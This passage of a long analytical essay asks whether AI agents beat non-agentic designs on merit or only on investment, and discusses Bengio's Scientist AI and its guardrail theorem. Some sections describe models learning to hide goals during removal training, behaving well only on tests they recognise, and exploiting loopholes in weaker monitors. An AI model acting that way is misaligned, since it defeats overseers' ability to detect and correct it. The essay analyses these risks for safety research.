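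The next wave began in 2023. AutoGPT, a free program released that March, used GPT-4 to break a goal into smaller tasks and carry them out in turn. It quickly became one of the most popular projects on GitHub, but it often got stuck in loops and rarely finished anything complicated. In the same month Adept, a start-up building agents to operate office software, raised $350 million. Amazon hired its chief executive and several of his co-founders in June 2024, though Adept had never had a widely used product. In spring 2024, the start-up Rabbit began shipping a $199 handheld device that it said would operate people's apps for them, but at launch it worked with only a handful of services. Cognition's coding agent Devin, announced in March 2024, solved about 14% of the SWE-bench problems it attempted, by the company's own figures.

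Biggs suggests studying self-fulfilling beliefs through cases where people believed something that turned out to be false, because these separate the effect of the belief from the effect of the facts. The 2023 agent boom comes close to such a case. Many people thought agents were about to work, but the models weren't good enough. Their belief brought in money, programmers and publicity, but it couldn't make customers keep using products that failed. Coding agents came into wide use only in 2025 and early 2026, after developers had trained better models. Many of these agents still ran a loop much like AutoGPT's, so the improvement in models probably mattered more than the enthusiasm.

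Expectations may still have helped fund that improvement. Investors didn't give up on agents after the early failures, and Cognition later raised far more money. If people had expected non-agentic designs to win, AutoGPT's failure might have halted investment in agents for years. Developers of a non-agentic design with an equally poor first product would find it harder to raise more money, especially if investors assume that a good non-agentic design would already have funding.

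## Do shared foundation models make it cheap to change design?

A developer that lost confidence in agents would not have to start over, because agents and non-agentic designs can start from the same foundation model. Much of the money spent on agents has therefore also paid for something a non-agentic design could use. If that were true of nearly all the money, developers could change design cheaply whenever they had a reason to, and it would be wrong to call agents locked in.

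In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki writes that a developer builds a large computer, uses it to train a predictor on a huge body of data, and then brings out the predictor's latent abilities with prompts, further training or RL. This view, which is close to Barak's, supports the objection because an agent is then one of several things a developer can make from the same predictor.

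OpenAI tracks the predictor's quality with log-perplexity, which falls as the model gives more probability to the correct next token. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI has now gone below 0.8. Assuming natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to about 45% or more. Pachocki links these small gains to large new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity.

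The same scores also show how much later training can add. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi points out that the scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period to post-training and reasoning. The chart may be misleading, since OpenAI admits that it tested the models on little data. But according to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's capability without improving its score.

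### What each layer would cost to change

A developer switching from agents to a non-agentic design could keep some layers of its system but would have to replace others. The costs below are rough judgements because no developer seems to have published the cost of such a switch.

| Layer | Shared by both designs | Specific to agents | Cost of switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Almost everything | Very little | Very low |
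| First training on broad data | Almost everything | Very little | Low for anyone with access to the model |
| Later training on curated data | Code, science and other reference material | Records of agents' actions | Moderate, if the developer has to repeat this stage |
| Post-training | Practice in reasoning | Rewards for completing long tasks | High |
| Tools | Search and access to data | Software that carries out actions | Low to remove, but the work they did returns to people |
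| Company routines | Clear specifications and automatic tests | Delegated jobs and staff who supervise agents | High for heavy users |

Kourabi and Patel explain that RL favours chips with cheap memory, such as Amazon's Trainium, because it spends most of its time running the model rather than adjusting it. The same chips should suit a predictor that answers millions of questions, since it also spends most of its time running.

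Tools are more specialised because developers increasingly train a model and its tools together. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes how Cursor trained Composer in a simulated copy of its own agent software. A company that replaced this software with a display of suggestions would lose some of the benefit of that training.

Routines may be the hardest layer for customers to give up. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a survey asking the company's researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These are hypothetical answers from people who build agents, and they reflect the agents' usefulness as well as habits formed around them. A good tool AI would also make up for some of the loss.

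### Do developers really reuse base models?

A base model is a foundation model before post-training. If Kourabi and Patel are right that OpenAI built everything from o1 to GPT-5 on GPT-4o, the company got several generations of products from one initial training run. This is hard to confirm because, as AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* explains, OpenAI doesn't disclose which base each model uses, so outsiders guess from prices and knowledge cutoff dates. AI Futures Project thinks two models with different cutoff dates are very unlikely to share a base. Kourabi and Patel disagree, because OpenAI can move the cutoff by training an old base on newer data.

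Some indirect evidence supports reuse. The Next Web's headline *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* implies that the models in between used an older or only partly retrained base. The flat perplexity scores up to GPT-5.2 fit this, though OpenAI could also have trained several new bases of about the same quality. OpenAI probably reused its bases heavily, but it is less certain that GPT-4o was the base for all of these models.

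Cursor built a competitive agent before paying to train its own base model. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* names Kimi K2.5, an openly available model from the Chinese company Moonshot, as the starting point for both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5. Moonshot confirmed this for Composer 2 in a post reproduced by Willison (2026). Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI.

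A non-agentic project could save money in the same way, but it would need to check how the released model had been trained, because post-training may have given the model goals. In that case, the project would need a copy from before post-training, which the original developer might not have released.

### How much training now happens after the base?

Sharing a base model matters less if most of the training comes later. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that until recently, most language models used 100 times as much computing power in pre-training as in post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found new ways to train models to reason, and post-training began to grow quickly. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that the company used more computing power for post-training than the base model's developers had used for pre-training.

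| Model | Later training as a share of first training | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Most language models before the new methods | About 1% | Epoch AI |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro at launch | Probably under 5% | Kourabi and Patel |
| Qwen models, January 2026 | About 5% | Kourabi and Patel |
| Composer 1.5 | Over 100% | Cursor |
| Composer 2.5 | About 570% | Cursor |

The last figure comes from Cursor's statement that 85% of Composer 2.5's computing power went into additional training and RL, which leaves 15% for the original base (85 / 15 = 5.7). The 85% includes further training on code, so the share for RL alone is lower.

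If a non-agentic project could use any of these base models for free, but none of the later training, it would miss only about 1% of the computing power that went into the agent with a typical model from before the new methods, and 85% with Composer 2.5. The objection to lock-in was therefore much stronger when post-training was a small final step.

Cursor is an extreme case, since it makes a specialised agent from someone else's base model, and the leading laboratories haven't published comparable figures. Some post-training also serves both designs, as o1's practice on mathematics problems did. RL's share of training also depends on whether it is measured in calculations or chip time. In separate work on training costs, Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15–35% of their peak speed in pretraining but only 5–20% in RL. If RL makes up 10% of the calculations, and the chips run at 12.5% of peak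 speed in RL and 25% otherwise, RL takes up about 18% of the chips' time.

Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, provides another indication, reporting that the data supplier Scale AI was working mostly on RL by February 2026. This describes one supplier's work and doesn't show how any developer divides its computing power.

Developers are also using agents' records in earlier stages of training. Many now add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and RL, in which the model continues next-token prediction on selected data. According to Kourabi and Patel, Meta used 1 trillion tokens in this stage for a recent coding model, including records of an earlier version's attempts at tasks. They expect OpenAI to use five to ten times as many tokens. These totals cover all mid-training data, and the share made up of agents' records is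 unknown.

Such records could help a non-agentic predictor, since they show what happened after each action. But they also teach it what an agent would do next, which makes it easier to turn into an agent. A developer that wanted to avoid this would have to go back to a copy of the model from before mid-training and repeat that stage with other data.

### Changing supplier, product or objective

Business customers seem to move between models fairly easily. Many use model routers, programs that send each request to whichever model offers the best combination of price and quality. Big Technology's *What I Got Wrong About Meta's Muse* cites figures from the payments company Ramp, in which the share of AI spending that went to the most advanced models fell from 53% to 45% between the start of August and the start of September 2026. Customers have a strong incentive to switch, since a million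 output tokens cost $50 from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and $4.25 from Meta's Muse Spark.

OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* reports movement in the other direction among its own business customers. Between April and November, weekly requests per active user rose 3.5-fold for OpenAI's most advanced models and 1.4-fold for all models, so the advanced models' share of requests grew about 2.5-fold. Both findings can be true because Ramp measured spending across suppliers, while OpenAI counted requests from people who had stayed with it. Neither followed individual customers from one supplier to another, so we know that spending can shift quickly but not what a typical switch costs.

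Changing the product is a larger step for a developer, but companies have done it without replacing their models. The Next Web reported that OpenAI planned to use GPT-5.5 in a single application combining ChatGPT, its coding agent Codex and a browser agent. Cursor went from suggesting edits to selling an agent within a few years. Going back would be technically simple, since Cursor could have its agent propose a change and wait for approval. The product would then work like a tool, but its model would still have been trained to complete tasks.

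Changing the field's training objective would be much more expensive. Developers would have to reward accurate forecasts, for example, instead of completed tasks. They would need different graders and tests, staff with different experience, and customers willing to take back some of the work that agents now do. A developer that made the change alone would also lose sales in the meantime.

The ease of switching between suppliers is little evidence of how hard it is to change design, because nearly all the leading suppliers sell agents. On Arthur's island, drivers could buy a different make of car at any time, but this didn't make it easier to change which side of the road everyone drove on. Competition may even make changing design harder, because a developer that trains a safer but less useful model will quickly lose customers if they can leave within a day.

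### Adding agency and removing it

Turning a capable predictor into an agent takes little work. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) notes that models on their own can answer questions and summarise documents, while software such as Codex or Claude Code breaks a large project into tasks that a model can handle. AutoGPT appeared within weeks of GPT-4, but such agents worked well only after developers had trained models much further.

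Removing agency is harder because a developer can disconnect a system's tools in minutes without removing its goal-directedness, which post-training may have spread across billions of connections in the network. The developer also might not know everything that needs to be removed, since a model can learn habits from RL that nobody intended, such as Composer's malformed commands.

The safest option is to return to a copy saved before post-training. This avoids the learned goals but also loses the gains in reasoning that came with them. The alternative is to train the goals away by rewarding answers that show no sign of them. A model could get that reward by losing its goals or by learning to hide them, and the developer would see the same answers in both cases.

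Testing helps only if the model behaves normally during the tests. Suppose that each of 20 independent tests has a 10% chance of exposing a hidden goal. The chance that at least one exposes it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If the model recognises half the tests and behaves well in those, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when developers are testing them, and current methods of checking their aims to work less well, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

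The claim that goals are hard to remove, which is this half of the asymmetry, still rests mostly on argument. Goals learned in post-training might be shallow and easy to train away. An experiment could test this by giving a model a known goal, training it to lose the goal, and having a separate team look for traces. Until someone shows that removal works reliably, a developer who needs a model without goals has good reason to start from the base model.

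Starting from the base is affordable, which weakens the claim that agents are locked in. But it also lets agents use most improvements to the base. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that better prediction in the training before RL led to better performance after it. Suppose that each unit of money spent on a non-agentic predictor adds 0.5 to its value and 0.45 to the value of agents. Suppose also that each unit spent on agents adds 0.5 to their value and only 0.1 to the predictor's. A unit spent on the predictor then narrows the gap by 0.05 and a unit spent on agents widens it by 0.4, so offsetting one unit spent on agents would take eight spent on the predictor.

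The owner of a successful non-agentic system would also struggle to keep it non-agentic. "What should I do next?" is an ordinary question for a tool AI, so the loop that Bengio and colleagues warned about would be hard to spot. A company that runs the system on its own servers could look for customers who send thousands of such requests an hour, or refuse requests for commands that a computer can execute, though it would also block some legitimate users. If the company lets people download the model, it can't do either.

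## What is Scientist AI, and why have large developers not built it?

Because goals are hard to remove from a trained model, Bengio wants to build one that never acquires them. In 2025 he and his colleagues described Scientist AI as a world model that proposes theories to explain data, combined with an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) supplies the mathematics that description lacked. The system's central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Training pushes this number toward the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability a perfect reasoner would reach from prior assumptions and all the training data.

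### "Someone claimed X" and "X is true"

A model trained to predict text learns what people say, whether or not it is true. LawZero would relabel the text before training. Most of it would become "communication acts", which record which source made which claim, and when. Only direct measurements, proved statements and the results of running programs would count as known facts. The system would use the same factual form for hypotheses not yet known to be true or false, such as "the drug works".

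Suppose a company announces that its lung drug works. The system accepts that the company said so, but treats the claim itself as a hypothesis. If 20% of such drugs work, and companies announce success for 95% of the drugs that work and 60% of those that don't, the announcement raises the probability that this one works to only 28%, which is (0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.6). A model that had learned to imitate press releases would be more likely to follow the announcement with more praise for the drug.

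On most subjects, the training data contain many claims but few verified facts. So when someone claims X, training requires the system to include "X is true" among the possible explanations for the claim and give it a probability. A component called the Explainer proposes other explanations, such as that a company made the claim to raise its share price. The Predictor estimates the probability of each explanation and averages its answer over them. It can also answer immediately, without considering explanations, but less reliably. Users can read the explanations behind a slower answer.

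Bengio told Rob Wiblin in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in April 2026 that the system needs some verified facts to learn the difference between the two forms. These facts are easiest to obtain in mathematics and programming. Wiblin asked whether what the system learned there would carry over to subjects such as psychology. Bengio replied that if it didn't, the system would lack confidence and give probabilities far from 0 and 1. That would be honest, but few people would pay for a system that answered "about 50%" to most questions about human behaviour. Bengio and colleagues treat the carry-over as an assumption that researchers still have to test. They also specify what the relabelling must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm for it.

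### No reward for the effects of an answer

The design's main safety rule is consequence invariance, which means that training must never favour one version of the Predictor over another because of what happens when people use its answers.

This matters because a forecast can change the event it is about, as the rumour did at Merton's bank. Suppose a regulator publishes a trusted AI's estimate of the chance that such a bank will fail, and the real chance becomes whatever the estimate was, whether 5% or 99%. Either forecast would be accurate, but the 99% forecast would have the better expected Brier score (0.0099 against 0.0475, where lower is better). A developer who rewarded the AI for the scores of its published forecasts would therefore be training it to make forecasts that cause banks to fail.

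Bengio thinks earlier researchers rejected oracles partly because they assumed that developers would have to train them this way. Scientist AI would instead learn only from a fixed set of past data. Developers could later add the results of its forecasts as ordinary observations to the data for a new training run, but could not use them to reward the current version or to choose among saved copies. LawZero could therefore learn from use, but not through anything like Cursor's five-hour loop.

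The Predictor can still answer questions about the future, including what would happen if someone published a particular answer. When several forecasts would each come true if published, as with the bank, the surrounding software selects one using rules that people have written and can inspect. These rules might favor the forecast that would lead to the least harm.

The formal definition of consequence invariance relies on symmetry. It covers any relabelling of possible futures that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails in every future coin toss. A predictor is consequence-invariant if relabelling its questions in this way doesn't change the probabilities it gives, and training must treat a predictor and its relabelled version alike. Bengio and colleagues use the example of a number that moves up or down by one at each step, in a direction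 that published forecasts can influence. Swapping up and down turns a predictor that steers the number toward +5 into one that steers it toward −5. A consequence-invariant predictor must pull equally toward both, so it can't bring the number to +5 from every starting point. It could still steer the number toward zero, because the swap leaves zero where it is. Consequence invariance therefore gives only partial protection, and developers would find it hard to confirm just by watching a system's behaviour.

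### The safety result and its assumptions

Before the system releases an answer, software called the guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate the chance of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it isn't. If releasing the answer would raise that chance too much, the guardrail withholds it. People have to choose which harm to guard against and how much risk to accept.

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it, even behind the guardrail, would raise the odds of that harm above a limit for the whole period of use. Their main theorem bounds the probability that training produces such a Predictor:

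probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R and C are defined using a huge number of networks with random settings, sorted into narrow bands by how badly they do on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any band, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share within a band. After training, the dangerous share of every band is therefore at most C × R, and so is the average over all the bands, which is the probability of getting a dangerous network. If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, that probability is at most one in a billion. The difficult part is showing that R and C are small.

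The argument for a small R is that serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. In one of the paper's examples, a guardrail checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To let the chatbot badly harm 100 healthy users, the guardrail might have to wrongly approve 100 important replies to each, or 10,000 in all. If one network in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

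Bengio and colleagues present this number only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent. But the number depends heavily on whether errors have common causes, as a neural network's errors often do. If all 10,000 errors came from a single mistaken belief, such as that a certain kind of reassurance is harmless, the share would be one in 100. In an appendix, they acknowledge that their argument for rarity could fail if the harmful errors barely affect the training objective.

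They argue that C should be small because consequence-invariant training provides no signal toward harmful effects and could favour dangerous networks only by accident. Nobody can calculate C or R directly. Researchers could refute a claim that R is tiny by finding many dangerous networks in one band, but failing to find any wouldn't prove the claim.

The safety case also assumes that a perfect Predictor behind the guardrail would be safe over the whole period of use. Approving each answer separately doesn't guarantee this. If each answer raised the odds of harm by 1% and the increases compounded, 1,000 answers would raise the odds about 21,000-fold, turning a risk of one in a million into about 2%.

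Bengio and colleagues exclude mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, hostile requests meant to trick the system, groups of interacting Predictors, and agents built on top of the design. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that a safe method could still be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons", and that LawZero's board is meant to help with decisions such as whom to share the work with. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety", but also calls the argument a formal case that rests on assumptions, which is closer to what the theorem establishes.

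### How LawZero plans to test it

The 2026 paper leaves experiments to future work. Bengio described two kinds of test to 80,000 Hours. In one, LawZero would train models with fewer than about 10 billion connections from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. These models would be too small to compete commercially, but the comparison would be fair. In the other, LawZero would take a larger existing model, perhaps a base model, and train it further with the new objective and relabelled data. This would produce a more capable system than the small models and cost much less than building a large model, but the system would lack the mathematical guarantee, which requires training from scratch.

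The tests are meant to show that honesty improves without a loss of capability, but LawZero has already had trouble measuring capability. Bengio said LawZero had found in its experiments that most openly available models score worse on benchmarks after a little extra training on anything, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to the tests. It would help to compare each model given Scientist AI training with an identical copy given the same amount of ordinary training. If the model's score fell from 70 to 64 and the copy's fell from 70 to 65, only one point of the loss would come from the new method.

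### From guardrail to agent

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed three uses for Scientist AI: helping scientists with their research, checking the actions of agents, and helping researchers build more powerful AI safely. LawZero has prioritized checking agents because companies could add a guardrail to products they already sell. For example, the guardrail would estimate the probability that an agent's command would cause harm, and block the command if that probability was too high. Companies already have monitors for this, but Bengio thinks the small ones are too easy to fool. He doesn't trust the large ones to be honest because they are usually language models trained much like the agents they monitor.

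It isn't clear how much this would cost. Wiblin suggested a monitor as capable as the agent would double the computing bill, and Bengio said that was roughly right. Bengio also said a guardrail could use less computing power because it specialises in predicting harm. But he had warned that an agent may find loopholes in a monitor less intelligent than itself, so a cheaper guardrail may not be enough for the most capable agents.

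The Predictor could help scientists choose experiments. If two theories are equally plausible, an experiment that would succeed 90% of the time under one and 10% under the other is far more informative than one with success rates of 60% and 50%. Bengio uses this to answer the objection that a system unable to act will learn less. As with Karnofsky's tool, people could carry out the experiment themselves.

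In the April interview, he said LawZero's next step after the guardrail would be an agent. For each possible action, software would use the Predictor to estimate how likely the action was to achieve the user's goal and how likely it was to cause harm. Suppose an agent recruiting hospitals for the drug trial could send a hospital either full patient records, with an 80% chance of success and a 5% chance of harm, or an anonymous summary, with a 60% chance of success and a 0.1% chance of harm. If the limit on the chance of harm were 1%, the agent would send the summary.

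Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that users might turn Scientist AI into an agent with much the same loop. LawZero now plans to build the loop itself, with a guardrail inside it. Bengio would use one network both to choose actions and to check them, and train it not to exploit uncertainty in its own estimates of harm. The published theorem doesn't extend to such an agent, although LawZero says it is working on agentic versions.

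Bengio told 80,000 Hours that agents with goals are "what the world is demanding and building". If a leading advocate of non-agentic AI expects to need an agent to satisfy customers, agents probably have an intrinsic advantage in usefulness. He does not concede that they are more intelligent, though. He expects Scientist AI to be more capable than an ordinary model trained with the same resources, because it would reason in explicit steps and look for causes that hold in new situations. If an agent built this way succeeded, it would suggest that developers had neglected a good training method, but it wouldn't show that customers would have been content with tools.

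### Why haven't companies adopted it?

Wiblin doubted that Scientist AI would be more capable, because if it were, he would expect companies to be spending more on it. Bengio gave two reasons why they weren't. He had not yet published the mathematics, so he didn't think they really understood the design. They were also competing so fiercely that they concentrated on small changes to their current method. He said they could afford to try a different one, but it would take staff, new code and, above all, attention.

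The second reason draws on his conversations with people inside the leading companies, so it is informed, but he has an obvious interest in explaining the neglect without blaming the design. This reason also fits the companies' incentives. Wiblin pointed out that a leading company risks falling behind if it moves a fifth of its staff to a project that fails, while a company that is already losing has less to lose.

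Suppose such a project has a 20% chance of working. A leader with a 50% chance of winning the market might go up to 70% if the project works and down to 40% if it doesn't, for an average of 46%, so the project isn't worth the risk. A struggling company with a 5% chance might go up to 40% or down to 3%, for an average of about 10%, so it should try. Bengio found the idea plausible, but neither he nor Wiblin named a company that might do it. If struggling companies also turn the design down, the leaders' fear of falling behind can't be the whole explanation.

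### How much does neglect count against the design?

Bayes' rule gives a way to answer Wiblin's question. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that Scientist AI is a good design, meaning that it would be more capable than current methods. They also think that companies ignore good designs 70% of the time and bad ones 95% of the time. The probability that the design is good and ignored is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and the probability that it is bad and ignored is 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665. Once they learn that companies have ignored it, the probability that it is good becomes

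0.21 / (0.21 + 0.665) = 0.24.

Neglect lowers the estimate only from 30% to 24%, because companies would probably have ignored the design either way. The result changes a great deal if companies are better at recognising good designs:

| How often companies ignore a good design | Probability that this design is good, given neglect |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4% |
| 40% | 15% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 95% | 30% |

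In the bottom row, companies ignore good and bad designs equally often, so neglect is no evidence either way about a design's quality. Neural networks were neglected for a long time, which is a reason to think that good designs often go unnoticed, although today's companies have much more money to try out ideas.

The three companies' decisions are closer to one piece of evidence than to three, because the companies face the same competitive pressure and in April had the same unpublished mathematics to base their decisions on. Treating the decisions as independent would lower the probability to 15%, which would exaggerate the evidence from their neglect.

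Future neglect should be stronger evidence against the design than past neglect, because LawZero released the mathematics in July 2026 and companies can now judge it for themselves. Suppose a small-scale test succeeds and companies still ignore the design. If they would ignore a good design only 40% of the time after such a test, the estimate would drop from 24% to about 12%. Even then, their neglect would mainly be evidence about capability and profit, since companies can't charge for most of the safety benefit.

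### Could it arrive in time?

According to Wiblin's summary, critics doubt that the approach would be as technically sound in practice as in theory. They also think that leading models are improving so fast, and cost so much to match, that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter.

The first doubt is well founded. Nobody can calculate the exact Bayesian posterior for a problem this large, so a real Predictor would only approximate it, and the arguments for its accuracy assume ever more data and computing power. Bengio answers the second doubt by proposing to release an early guardrail that may not meet all the theorem's conditions, then improve it if time allows. This makes the first problem worse, because the version LawZero could finish soonest has the weakest guarantee.

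Wiblin also explained why most technical safety researchers work on fixing current systems. If the fixes could reduce the risk of disaster from 50% to 10%, they would remove 40 percentage points of risk, and a perfect design could then remove only the last 10. This calculation assumes that the fixes will work. If there is an even chance that they will do nothing, the remaining risk averages 30%, so a perfect design would remove three times as much risk on average. Bengio wants researchers to pursue both.

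LawZero has far less money than the companies it hopes to influence. Bengio developed it within Mila, the Quebec AI institute he founded, and made it a nonprofit to protect it from commercial and political pressure, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. The Logic puts its initial donations at a reported US$30 million. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* gives a figure of $40 million without specifying the currency, so this may be the same money in Canadian dollars. Bengio said that by April 2026 LawZero had raised about US$35 million from philanthropy.

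LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million in September. Canada is providing C$150 million and Germany €100 million, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. Ministers from both countries praised the design's safety but also stressed technological sovereignty, so the grant is limited evidence that the design will work.

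At roughly 1.4 Canadian dollars to the US dollar, the full grant would bring LawZero's total to about US$250 million. Bengio thinks hundreds of millions would be enough for a proof of concept, but a full-scale model trained from scratch would need billions. If a full-scale model cost $2 billion, LawZero could have paid for less than 2% of it in April and could pay for about an eighth now. In practice LawZero could pay for less, because the grant also has to cover more researchers, an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada. Bengio hopes that a successful small model will persuade companies to pay for a large one.

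## How can intrinsic usefulness be told apart from accumulated investment?

Whether agents have an intrinsic advantage depends on how they would compare with non-agentic designs that had received equal investment, and nobody has observed that comparison. Investment here means the money, computing power, data and engineering time put into a specific design, not into a shared foundation model.

### Why current scores can't settle the question

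A simple formula shows the difficulty:

performance = intrinsic merit + b × log10(investment)

The logarithm counts tenfold increases, so b is the number of points that each tenfold increase in investment adds. In an invented case, agents score 80 after $10 billion of investment and a rival design scores 50 after $100 million. The agents have had 100 times as much, which is two tenfold increases, so investment explains 2b of the 30-point gap:

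| Value of b | Points explained by investment | Points left for intrinsic merit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 15 | 30 | 0 |
| 20 | 40 | −10 (the rival is better) |

The scores and budgets are the same in every row, so they can't show which row is right. That takes separate evidence about b.

The designs may also have different values of b. Suppose b is 10 for agents and 15 for the rival. With $100 million each, agents would lead by 60 to 50, but with $10 billion each, both would score 80. The intrinsic advantage of agents can therefore depend on how much investment both designs receive, so a claim about that advantage should specify the amount.

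Researchers have so far made only narrower comparisons, each of which holds something constant.

### One model, with and without tools

The simplest method is to give one model the same tasks twice, once with tools and once without. This holds the model and its training constant.

Tools make a large difference on tasks that require action. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) compared models that could only reply in a chat with the same models working in a loop with access to a local workspace. Among Qwen models with more than 2 billion parameters, the workspace raised the pass rate by 24 to 65 percentage points. A model with 4 billion parameters gained the most and one with 27 billion the least. These figures probably overstate an agent's advantage over a tool AI, because a tool AI's user could run a program and paste any error back into the chat.

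The results are less one-sided on tasks that require only an answer. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine, long documents and following detailed instructions. They compared each model's scores when it answered directly with its scores when it worked in a sandbox, an isolated computer where it could run commands, edit files and use the internet. The sandbox raised scores in 34 of the 42 comparisons. GPT-5's score rose from 87.8 to 97.9 in mathematics but fell from 55.8 to 49.0 in biomedicine.

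Much of the gain may come from calculation rather than freedom to act. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), two models solved one step of a long problem by running a program. On the next step, they could still see the program and its output and make up to three revisions, but they could no longer run code. Both models got less than 1% right. A non-agentic predictor could avoid this failure by passing its calculations to an ordinary program, without having any goals.

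*How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?* (2026) used a stricter design, which the researchers registered before running the tests. Models had to find the part of a program that needed changing, either with plain text search or with extra tools that describe how the code fits together. The task, model, prompt and random seed stayed the same. Another version kept the extra tools but changed the content they returned, which showed that the gain came from the information and not from having more tools. Larger models gained less. Accuracy rose from 11.4% to 21.4% for a model with 4 billion parameters, but only from 28.9% to 31.4% for one with 32 billion.

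Giving a model a tool it doesn't need can make its answers worse. In *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026), models received questions they could answer unaided, along with a related but unnecessary tool. Across all the models, only 63.5% of responses contained the correct answer. The strongest Gemini model lost about a third of its correct answers, while a much smaller open model lost almost none.

### Training changes the result

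The main confounder in all these tests is that developers have already trained current models to act. A model trained to use tools will gain more from them than one that wasn't, so the tests measure past investment as well as intrinsic usefulness.

Two DeepSeek models illustrate this. In DeepSeek's figures, which NVIDIA reproduces, the older R1-0528 scored 17.7% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools and 24.8% with them. V3.1, which had more post-training in tool use, scored 15.9% without tools and 29.8% with them. The gain from tools nearly doubled, from 7 points to 14, although the newer model did slightly worse without them. The comparison isn't exact, because DeepSeek ran the older model's searches through a fixed workflow.

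Training can also tie a model to particular tools. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a model that kept calling tools from its training after researchers had replaced them with a plain command line. On one benchmark, 66% of its attempts ended after such calls. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) found that the results of comparisons between models with tools and models reasoning without them often changed with the wording of the prompt.

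Cheng and colleagues came closest to removing the confounder. They took a small Qwen model with 4 billion connections and trained one copy to answer directly and another to work in the sandbox, using reinforcement learning on the same general data. Averaging their results over the six subjects gives:

| Training added | Score when answering directly | Score when working in the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
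| None | 29.6 | 26.1 |
| Practice in answering | 29.3 | 28.4 |
| Practice in the sandbox | 31.2 | 36.1 |

Using the sandbox lowered the score by 3.6 points before the extra training in the sandbox and raised it by 4.9 points afterward. A researcher who tested only before that training would have concluded that freedom to act was a handicap.

When each copy worked the way Cheng and colleagues had trained it, the acting model led by 36.1 to 29.3. It also did slightly better when answering directly, which supports Branwen's claim that agents learn to think better. The lead was similar, 36.7 to 30.0, with a larger model of 30 billion connections.

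This is evidence of an intrinsic advantage, though on a small scale. The two copies had the same data but not necessarily the same computing power, since an attempt with many actions can take longer than a direct answer. Practice in answering barely helped the small model, so this practice may have been a poor form of training. Neither copy practised giving accurate probabilities, which is how Bengio would train a non-agentic system. Both copies also began with whatever tool training their developer had already given them.

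### Agents and fixed pipelines

Another method compares an agent with a fixed pipeline, in which programmers decide the sequence of steps in advance and the model only answers the question at each step. If both use the same model, the main difference is whether the programmers or the model decides what to do next.

Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) built such a pipeline, *Agentless*, for SWE-bench problems. It first has the model pick the files that probably contain the fault from a list of the project's files, then narrows the search to functions and lines. The model then writes 40 candidate changes, along with tests meant to reproduce the fault. Ordinary software runs these tests and the project's existing ones, and submits the change that does best.

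The pipeline, using GPT-4o, solved 32% of 300 problems for $0.70 each. SWE-agent, a well-known open agent, solved between 18% and 23% for $1.62 to $2.53 each, depending on the model. Several commercial agents solved more, up to 43%, but most of their makers hadn't published how they worked. OpenAI adopted the pipeline to demonstrate the coding ability of GPT-4o and o1.

Xia and colleagues also found that for 42% of the problems, at least one candidate change was correct. A programmer who always recognised it would therefore have beaten the automatic selection by 10 percentage points. Having a programmer choose is close to how a tool AI would work, although checking 40 changes would take a lot of time.

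By 2025 developers could train models specifically for either approach. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model mainly for a pipeline in *Kimi-Dev*, where it fixed bugs and wrote tests. It solved 60.4% of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, the best result of any pipeline they listed. They then trained it on 5,016 records of an agent's work, and it solved 48.6% when run as an agent.

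Scores for four models suggest when agents overtook pipelines:

| Model | In a fixed pipeline | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.8% | 49.0% |
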